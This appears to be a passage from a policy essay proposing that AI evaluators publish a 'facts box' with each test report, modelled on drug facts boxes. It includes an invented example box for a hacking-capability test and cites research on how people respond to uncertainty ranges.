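In the second trial, with 219 participants, 72% of those who saw the box could correctly state how much a cholesterol drug reduced the risk it targeted, compared with 9% of those who saw the small print. Most of the small-print group overestimated the benefit, 65% by a factor of ten or more.

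These effects are much larger than those of the short explanations, though the trials measured different things, the 2009 samples were small, and the box's inventors ran both trials. Still, the small print contained a lot of information that almost nobody could use. The same may be true of AI developers' system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages. In 2013 the FDA said it needed at least three to five more years to decide whether to adopt the boxes.

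### A facts box for an AI test

An institute or auditor could publish a similar box with every report. This one describes an invented test:

| | |
|---|---|
| **Examined** | The version on sale since 3 March, with its safeguards off, for 12 working days. Hacking only. |
| **Found** | Finished a simulated attack on a company network in 4 of 20 attempts. The developer's previous model finished 1 of 20. |
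| **Refused** | The testers asked for the developer's own hacking results and for permission to fine-tune the model. The developer refused the second request. |
| **Removed** | Two passages about computing costs, at the developer's request. Neither affects the findings. |
| **Confidence** | The true success rate is probably between 8% and 42%. A more skilled team might do better. |
| **Not tested** | Biological weapons, deception, and copies used only inside the company. |

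The comparison with the previous model gives readers a baseline, as the column for patients who didn't take the drug does. Without it, few readers would know whether 4 out of 20 was alarming.

Developers would most dislike the line on refusals, but it matters most to readers who wonder what the testers missed. Transluce has promised a record of this kind for its work at OpenAI. The line on removals is a short redaction statement like those METR already publishes. The testers should also state in the confidence line whether their opinion has changed since their last report, because British officials failed to tell the public when opinion on the safety of beef had changed.

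Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them the public's trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, that tested this with 5,780 participants. Giving a range around a number reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly. Vague verbal warnings that the number might be higher or lower reduced trust more. An institute should therefore lose less trust by reporting a range, such as "between 8% and 42%", than by saying "some uncertainty remains".

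A good box will do little if the press release leaves it out. The National Academies' workshop summary *Characterizing and Communicating Uncertainty in the Assessment of Benefits and Risks* (2014) lists the point that journalists often rely mainly on the FDA's press releases. The limits of a test therefore belong in the release's first sentence, as in "AISI spent 12 days testing whether the model could hack company networks, and tested nothing else".

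Developers may avoid auditors who print refusals in a box, unless every auditor has to include the same lines. Readers also can't check whether the testers left a refusal out, so they have to trust the testers to fill in the box honestly.

AISI or METR could cheaply test whether such a box works for AI. Either could show 1,000 people a headline saying that it had tested a model, add the box for half of them, and ask everyone what they thought the testers had ruled out.
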